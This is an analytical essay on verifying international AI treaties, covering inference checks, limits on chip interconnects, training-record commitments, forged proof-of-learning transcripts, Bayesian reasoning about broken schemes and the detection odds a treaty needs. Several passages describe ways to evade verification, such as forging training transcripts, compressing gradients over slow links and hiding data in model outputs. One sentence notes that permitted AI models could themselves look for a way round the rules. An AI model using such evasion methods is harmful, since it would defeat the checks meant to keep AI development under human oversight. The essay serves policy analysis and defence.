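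If an agreement lets existing models run, the verifier has to check inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions or do tasks. Re-execution is simpler for inference than for training because the approved model's weights stay fixed and the developer can commit to them once. Each answer depends only on those weights, the user's request and a few recorded settings, so the verifier can recompute any answer without following a long chain of checkpoints, though hardware noise still causes small differences. The parties do not need to know how the weights were produced, because they can approve a model by testing it.

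The verifier must also make sure that chips serving approved models aren't secretly training others. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. Training across many groups normally requires them to exchange gradients, which are about as large as the model, while serving a model only requires sending short text answers. At one megabyte per second, the slow link could carry roughly 250,000 tokens a second, but sending one gradient for a trillion-weight model, at two bytes per weight, would take about 23 days. Developers can compress gradients or exchange them less often, so a treaty would need to leave a wide margin.

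Agreements that allow some training depend most heavily on training records. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives the example of a rule requiring developers to register commitments to every checkpoint and the training data used along the way with at least one independent body, without revealing the checkpoints or data. The proposal would also use network taps to record what the chips exchange. The verifier would then recompute random samples of the committed records in a facility with no outside connections. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace recomputation if they become practical.

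Besides these repairs to the 2021 scheme, the taps provide evidence from outside the prover's own files. A forger would have to make the transcript agree with the recorded traffic, which should be much harder than satisfying a tolerance alone. But somebody has to install trustworthy taps throughout a rival's data centres.

The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues falls between a ban and a system of permits. It would limit the scale of training rather than forbid all of it, halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. Verification would rely on tracking chips and checking how their owners use them. Training proofs would help to show that a permitted run stayed small, but the agreement wouldn't have to depend on them alone.

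### Verifying use first

In late 2026, researchers debated whether to focus on verifying inference and leave training for later. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) reports growing interest in this approach and cites *AI 2040* as explicitly advocating it. The plan in *AI 2040* is to verify that monitored chips run only permitted models, which could support a coordinated pause on training, and to add verified training afterwards. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the necessary technology is one to two years away.

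*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* explains how inference checks could also obstruct training. One measure is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, before a developer can finish copying a new checkpoint to the machines that would use it. Another is to recompute the models' outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry a hidden message. The owner of a group of chips that sent out a gigabyte of text a day could then smuggle out less than 100 kilobytes. This limit matters for reinforcement learning because producing the model's attempts looks much like ordinary use, but a developer has to get them out to train on them.

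The author guesses that any one of these measures would make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that finding a way around them would take at least a year unless AI does the research quickly. The measures might take about a year to put in place, so governments could have two years to develop better verification.

That exception matters because the permitted models could be the systems that look for a way around the rules. The engineering may also be harder than it sounds. In an initial test by Amodo, provably wiping one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes of memory unwiped. Keeping large storage drives outside the racks might solve much of this.

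Cryptographic proofs of inference, which have advanced faster than proofs of training, could help too. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system a company could use to commit to a model and prove that a given response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

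Lui warns against concentrating all or most technical and political effort on inference, though she doesn't dismiss that work or argue for going straight to verified training. She writes that verifying training is arguably harder but would allow some training to continue. If researchers neglect training verification during a pause, governments could later have to choose between extending the ban and permitting training that they can't check.

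An indefinite ban would also become harder to maintain. Baker and colleagues expect violations to get easier over time, because companies will make more and faster chips, and better algorithms will need less computing power. They see verification as a way to gain time for building defences. On that view, starting with verification of use only postpones the need for proofs of training.

A pause on training also leaves research unrestricted. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that if only training runs were paused, unused software improvements would build up. Capabilities could jump when training resumed, or another country could steal the improvements in the meantime. He wants AI companies to report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and outside customers, and independent auditors to check the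 figures. A rule could then, for example, cap AI research at 10% of a company's computing power.

To enforce such a cap, an auditor would have to know what a model was working on, as well as which model it was. Even a perfect proof of inference doesn't show what the model was working on. AI inspectors could read the recorded activity and look for forbidden uses. A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that the inspectors would raise so many false alarms that a cheating state could persuade everyone to ignore them. The objection is plausible, and it also applies to training when a rule concerns the purpose of a run instead of its size.

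Lifland has medium confidence in his proposal. He makes a stronger, more general argument that almost any limit on AI development fails if a developer can do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Even a requirement to get approval before each training run would fail in that case, including when every approved run comes with a flawless proof of training.

### US–China talks in 2026

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal outcome of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing, but the United States at first issued no matching statement. Asia Society warns that the two countries' rivalry leaves such talks vulnerable to concerns about intentions, access and verification.

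The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that, by September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses new commitments that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had also just made.

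A dialogue in itself needs no proof of training. That need would arise if the two governments agreed to let training continue within limits.

On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum published the paper by Shih and colleagues, which aims to help the two countries prepare for more capable AI systems. It describes verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure as three complementary approaches, so an agreement would not depend on proofs alone. Shih and colleagues say that the available methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with public authorities and companies. They also consider how to develop verification tools that both countries trust. For re-execution, this would mean agreeing on the chips and software used for checking before there is a result to dispute.

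## Whether the broken schemes support scepticism about AI treaties

Several writers on security policy argue that an AI treaty would fail because nobody could verify compliance. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write, "Meaningful verification regimes are almost impossible against an adversary regime." (According to a note at the end of the article, the AI model Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section containing that sentence, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.) They argue that inspectors would have little to count, because one model can do legal work, help with an email scam and assist in designing proteins in a single day without any change in inventory for an inspector to see. They also expect China to cheat while American law holds American companies to the agreement.

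McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, are more concerned about access. They accept that inspectors can monitor nuclear weapons, whose components are often scarce, expensive or hard to move. To monitor AI, inspectors would probably need deep access to models, datasets and private code, and McBride and Thierer think it "highly unlikely that this access would be granted". They add that states cheat when their security or prosperity is at risk.

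Critics of this view mostly dispute the standard it sets. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, concedes that "perfect verification is impossible". Wagman, who used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants cheating to be detectable and to have serious enough consequences "that compliance becomes strategically rational". Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more optimistic, arguing that rules can constrain frontier development "in ways that can be verified, reported, and independently audited". *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with preparation, verification would be no harder than problems nuclear arms control has handled before. It also warns that states may be less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI, because they treat AI security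 as a lower priority.

Neither pair of sceptics mentions proof-of-learning, and none of Dodge and Hochberg's 42 endnotes cites it. The argument from the broken schemes is therefore a reconstruction of what a treaty sceptic could say. It has four premises:

1. Researchers forged the published schemes for proving training soon after publication.
2. Later schemes, including cryptographic ones, will probably fail in the same way.
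3. An AI treaty needs such a scheme.
4. A treaty is worth signing only if it would almost certainly expose a violation.

If all four were true, a government would have good reason to dismiss any prototype for verifying training.

### How many schemes attackers have broken

The first premise is true of the 2021 scheme, which was broken after five months. Whether it is true of the others is much less clear, because hardly anyone outside the teams that designed them has tried to break them. Chang and colleagues got a forged transcript past an earlier scheme based on six statistics. But no outside group seems to have published an attack on SciCheck, on Proof-of-Training-Steps or on Chang and colleagues' own design.

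A sceptic can fairly reply that a scheme nobody has attacked deserves little credit, and that the scheme that outsiders examined most closely failed. The record is too short to give a meaningful failure rate, but it gives no grounds for optimism either.

The case for scepticism also depends on what counts as a break. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log how they use their computing power, so that auditors can check how much goes into making models more capable. They published a list of attacks on their own basic method, concluded that it isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat, and then proposed extra measures. Counting this as another failed scheme would penalise them for looking for the weaknesses themselves. By contrast, the designers of the 2021 scheme claimed it was secure, and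 other people found the forgery.

### What a break should do to confidence in a design

The second premise is about prediction, and an example with invented numbers helps to show how much a break should count. Suppose that a government gives a new design a 20% chance of being sound. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence $E$, gives

$$P(\text{sound} \mid E) = \frac{0.2\,a}{0.2\,a + 0.8\,b}$$

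where $a$ is the probability of seeing that evidence if the design is sound, and $b$ is the probability of seeing it if the design is unsound.

| Evidence | $a$ (sound) | $b$ (unsound) | Chance that the design is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 20% |
| The designers publish it with successful tests of their own | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| It survives years of funded attack | 0.7 | 0.1 | 64% |
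| Someone breaks it during those years | 0.3 | 0.9 | 8% |

Each row starts again from 20%. Publication adds little because designers choose which attacks to test. An unsound design will therefore often pass too. The last two rows are the two possible results of the same long attack. Even a sound design has a 30% chance of being broken in this example, because attackers may find a mistake in the software or a badly chosen setting.

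If the design is first published with good tests and then attacked, the government's estimate before the attack is 27%. It would rise to 72% if the design survived and fall to 11% if the design were broken.

A break therefore counts heavily against a design. But a government that began at 20% should have expected one, since the chance of a break was $0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.9$, or 78%. The break lowers its estimate by only 12 percentage points, whereas survival would have raised it by 44. Someone who already doubted these schemes in early 2021 therefore learned little from the forgeries. The forgeries should have changed the minds of people who had taken the designers' own tests as strong evidence.

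The result depends on the two likelihoods, and several things can change them.

If only one or two small groups try to break a design, an unsound design might survive 60% of the time and a sound one 90%. These are the same likelihoods as for publication, so survival would raise the government's confidence only to 27%. Liu and Sharma's eight-hour attack on their own system with an AI coding agent is closer to this case than to years of funded attack.

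An intelligence service that finds a way to forge transcripts has good reason to keep it secret. If half of all breaks stay secret, the chance that no break is published is 0.85 for a sound design (0.7 plus half of 0.3) and 0.55 for an unsound one (0.1 plus half of 0.9). Years without a published break would then raise confidence only to 28%, compared with 64% if every break became public. A published break would still lower it to 8%, because secrecy halves both likelihoods and leaves their ratio unchanged. Secrecy therefore favours the sceptic, since it weakens the evidence from years without a published break but not the evidence from a published one.

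If designers repair a broken scheme and the new version then survives years of funded attack, the same likelihoods raise confidence in it from 8% to 37%, well above the figure for an untested new design. This assumes that the second group of attackers doesn't just repeat what the first one did. Fang and colleagues' scaled tolerance was a real repair to proof-of-learning, but it has not faced years of funded attack.

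*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) proposes a process that would help with the first two problems. Testers would agree on the threats in advance, disclose who pays them and have others replicate their results. For sensitive work, a panel with security clearance or the trust of both sides would publish its conclusions and its uncertainty but keep the methods secret. More attackers would then take part and more breaks would become known, although a state could still keep its best attack to itself.

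Extending the premise to cryptographic proofs is harder to justify. The 2021 forgeries exploited a tolerance for hardware noise and a predictable choice of checks, and a zero-knowledge proof of a whole training run has neither. The forgeries were therefore about as likely if zero-knowledge proofs of training are sound as if they are unsound. In the formula, $a$ and $b$ are about equal, so the forgeries are almost no evidence about whether these proofs are sound.

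A sceptic could answer that the forgeries also show that researchers overestimated how hard they had tried to break their own work. Cryptographers can make the same mistake, as the recently disproved conjectures about error-correcting codes showed. But their own work is better evidence about cryptography than proof-of-learning is. The more serious problem with cryptographic proofs of training is that they take so much computation that nobody can yet produce one for a frontier training run.

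So the second premise holds fairly well for new re-execution schemes that rely only on their designers' tests. It is weaker for designs that remove the faults that allowed the earlier forgeries, and it barely applies to zero-knowledge proofs.

### Whether a treaty depends on these schemes

The third premise is too broad, because a treaty that halts training doesn't need proofs of training, although they would be badly needed under one that permits training within limits. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies mainly on tracking chips and checking their use. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that states could probably verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. It predicts that rules on AI development in data centres will be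 verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort, but identifies technical and political barriers to verifying some other activities.

Daley considers a more modest bargain than a cap, in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above an agreed size and let the other monitor it. Both could continue developing AI without being surprised by the other. A joint secretariat would compare tamper-evident records of chip use with inventories of chips. The main danger would be an undeclared run. A forged transcript would matter mostly if it made a large run look like a small one or like some other kind of work.

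The sceptic's best reply is that the treaties with the least need for proofs of training are also the hardest for governments to accept. Governments want new models for their economies and armed forces, so they may agree only to a treaty that lets some training continue. Lui, on the other side of the debate, raises a similar concern when she warns against neglecting training verification. The third premise is roughly right for a treaty that allows some training, although transcripts would still be only part of the evidence.

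Problems with controlling chips support Dodge and Hochberg's case against treaty verification better than the forgeries do. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about the destination of servers containing restricted NVIDIA chips. A Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. If states can't keep track of chips, they lose the layer of verification on which most treaty plans depend. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, likewise thinks that nobody could enforce a pause without controlling the chip supply chain, including physical checks.

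But the same evidence counts against the policy that Dodge and Hochberg prefer, which is to deny advanced chips to China and its allies. That policy requires the United States to know where the chips go. Dodge and Hochberg argue that stricter policing could make it work for up to ten years. If so, stricter policing could also help a treaty. A treaty needs China's consent, which export controls don't. Still, it is hard to maintain both that governments can control access to computing power and that a ceiling on it can't be verified.

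Fixing proof-of-learning would leave most of Dodge and Hochberg's argument unchanged, because they worry about what people do with finished models, which no record of training can show. Proof-of-learning also never answered McBride and Thierer's objection about access, since verification in the 2021 scheme could expose nearly all the training data. A practical zero-knowledge proof would answer part of that objection by keeping the data and weights private. Their argument therefore depends more on whether such proofs become practical than on the forgeries of 2021 and 2022.

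### How much detection a treaty needs

Sceptics seldom say what chance of detection would satisfy them. One way to find a number is to work out when cheating stops being worthwhile. Let $G$ be what a state gains from a violation that nobody detects, $L$ what it loses if others catch it, and $p$ the chance that they do. If the value of complying is zero, the expected value of cheating is

$$(1-p)\,G - p\,L$$

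The treaty deters the violation when this is negative, so

$$pL > (1-p)\,G \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad p > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

A chance of detection above 20% is enough if the loss is four times the gain, but the chance must exceed 90% if the loss is only one ninth of the gain. The right-hand column below covers a violator that keeps its gain even when caught, for which the condition becomes $pL > G$.

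| Loss compared with gain | Detection needed if the violator forfeits its gain | Detection needed if it keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | Above 10% | Above 11% |
| 4 times | Above 20% | Above 25% |
| Equal | Above 50% | No chance is high enough |
| One quarter | Above 80% | No chance is high enough |
| One ninth | Above 90% | No chance is high enough |

The fourth premise therefore holds only in some cases, and much of the disagreement about AI treaties is about which case applies.

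Sceptics place AI near the bottom of the table. Dodge and Hochberg think that independent, cutting-edge AI will be essential to being a great power, so a state could gain a great deal by breaking a limit. Some people who favour a slowdown agree that the temptation is great. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead, and says that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Yet Anthropic concludes that the world should build the means to verify a pause, and expects that it would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

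Other treaty advocates place AI at the top of the table or beyond it. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* argues that superintelligence built with anything like current knowledge would kill everyone, including its builders, and that a government that understood this would have "no incentive" to rush ahead. For such a government, $G$ in the formula would be zero or negative, and the treaty would need hardly any detection to deter cheating. But deterrence depends on what a government believes, and one that doubted the danger, or trusted its own engineers to avoid it, would still expect a large gain from cheating.

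The ratio can also vary within one treaty. A state that trains a model slightly above the limit gains little and risks the whole agreement, while one that secretly races to build a decisive weapon might gain more than any sanction could take away. Verifiers could therefore accept a modest chance of catching small violations if they had a very high chance of catching the largest ones. Large runs also need more chips, power and time, which makes them easier to find.

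The timing of detection matters because a violator can keep most of what it gained once it has trained and copied the model. Daley warns that a verification system that detects a forbidden run only at that point "provides information, not a warning". He therefore wants checks during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps, from extra inspections to the loss of market access. Most re-execution schemes check a finished transcript, which may be too late. Committing to checkpoints during training helps only if someone also examines them before training ends.

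The loss $L$ is uncertain too, because somebody has to impose it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that no outside authority can force a state to obey an arms control agreement, so states mostly rely on reciprocity. It gives the example of Syria, where Bashar al-Assad used chemical weapons against civilians with minimal consequences. Dodge and Hochberg similarly point out that other countries knew about Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act. Suppose the penalty is four times the gain, but other states would impose it only a quarter of the time. The expected loss from being caught then equals the gain, and the probability of detection needed rises from 20% to 50%.

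These historical cases support scepticism better than the forged transcripts do. But the problem in them was enforcement after detection, which more certain detection would not have solved. Perfect verification can't make up for weak penalties if the parties to a treaty won't act on what they find.

Verification doesn't have to be exact to be useful. Dean and Larsen think their extra measures could limit the error in a company's reported use of computing power to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. In their illustration, work on improving capabilities takes 66% of a company's computing power without a slowdown and 20% with one. An error of 6% would not hide a difference that large, though it might hide a small breach of a 20% limit.

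### Who decides what is adequate

In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The inspections mattered because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each government's number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, not a measurement. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

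Opponents of a full ban also pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method could work, but how well depended on the geology, the construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters stressed how difficult the deception would be.

Forged training transcripts could play a similar part in a debate over an AI treaty. They are real, and a verifier that used the 2021 rules would be making a serious mistake. What they imply for a treaty depends partly on whether the forgery method works on a frontier model and whether the transcript also has to match records from network cables. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) advises verifiers to avoid planning around the worst case. That advice has limits for AI, where a single successful violation could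 matter more than one extra warhead. But someone who treats every possible evasion as decisive will reject any treaty, whatever the state of the technology.

### From a working prototype to an enforceable treaty

Some advocates make the opposite inference, that a treaty will hold if the technology for verifying it works. Center for Humane Technology's *We need AI treaties* claims that nuclear non-proliferation happened "largely because of technology", and that verification tools could now do the same for AI. The Lawfare article on privacy-preserving computation argues that, if the United States and China agreed on a treaty, they could verify each other's compliance without revealing their secrets. Amodo, which has an interest because it develops such tools, expects them to let both countries slow AI development without naive trust.

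This inference also needs four premises: the prototype works in its designers' tests, it keeps working on a frontier model when a hostile state attacks it, the facts it checks are enough to establish compliance, and states sign the treaty and enforce it. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be only 41%. The 80% figure is invented, and it is optimistic for some of the premises.

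A successful prototype establishes the first premise and little else. In the earlier example, publication with the designers' own tests raised the chance that a design was sound from 20% to only 27%. An advocate who treats such tests as near-proof makes the same kind of mistake as a sceptic who dismisses the whole field because of one forgery. Scale is also a problem for the advocate, because the largest complete audits of re-executed training covered only 100 steps.

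The third premise fails for any tool that checks only declared training, including the kind that Lawfare describes.

On the fourth, the nuclear record gives advocates some support. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Neither side had to trust the other. However, Moscow's consent was new, while X-ray imaging was decades old by then. Panda and McKeon accept that technology has at times limited nuclear verification but think the main obstacles were political. Their view is hard to reconcile with the Center for Humane Technology's account, and it better fits the dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven.

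Better technology can make agreement harder. Daley explains that the tools that find a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from permitted ones. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. The inspected state then offers less data, so the other side is less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which revive the fear of spying.

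Zero-knowledge proofs could weaken this cycle by limiting what each report reveals. Daley cites work on measuring and reducing such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this works for a whole treaty against a state. A proof can't limit what intelligence agencies learn by combining its result with satellite images, hiring records and power use. Governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept and who should judge an ambiguous result.

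Enforcement is a separate problem from verification. Chatham House observes that most international institutions cannot constrain states or AI companies, and that the UN generally can't override governments on technology. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their draft agreement does not yet exist.

Still, verification tools can affect political will. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that governments' ability to agree may depend on their ability to check compliance. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* predicts that AI arms control will fail without a way to check commitments, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that an agreement without one would have limited security benefits. A prototype could therefore remove one reason to refuse a treaty, though several others would remain.

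The Institute for Progress justifies work on verification in roughly this way. It recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, so that the two governments have the option of cooperating later. The nuclear precedent is encouraging, but an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. Daley thinks that would be too slow for AI, and suggests short rounds of testing that could begin in each country separately, before governments have fixed their negotiating positions.
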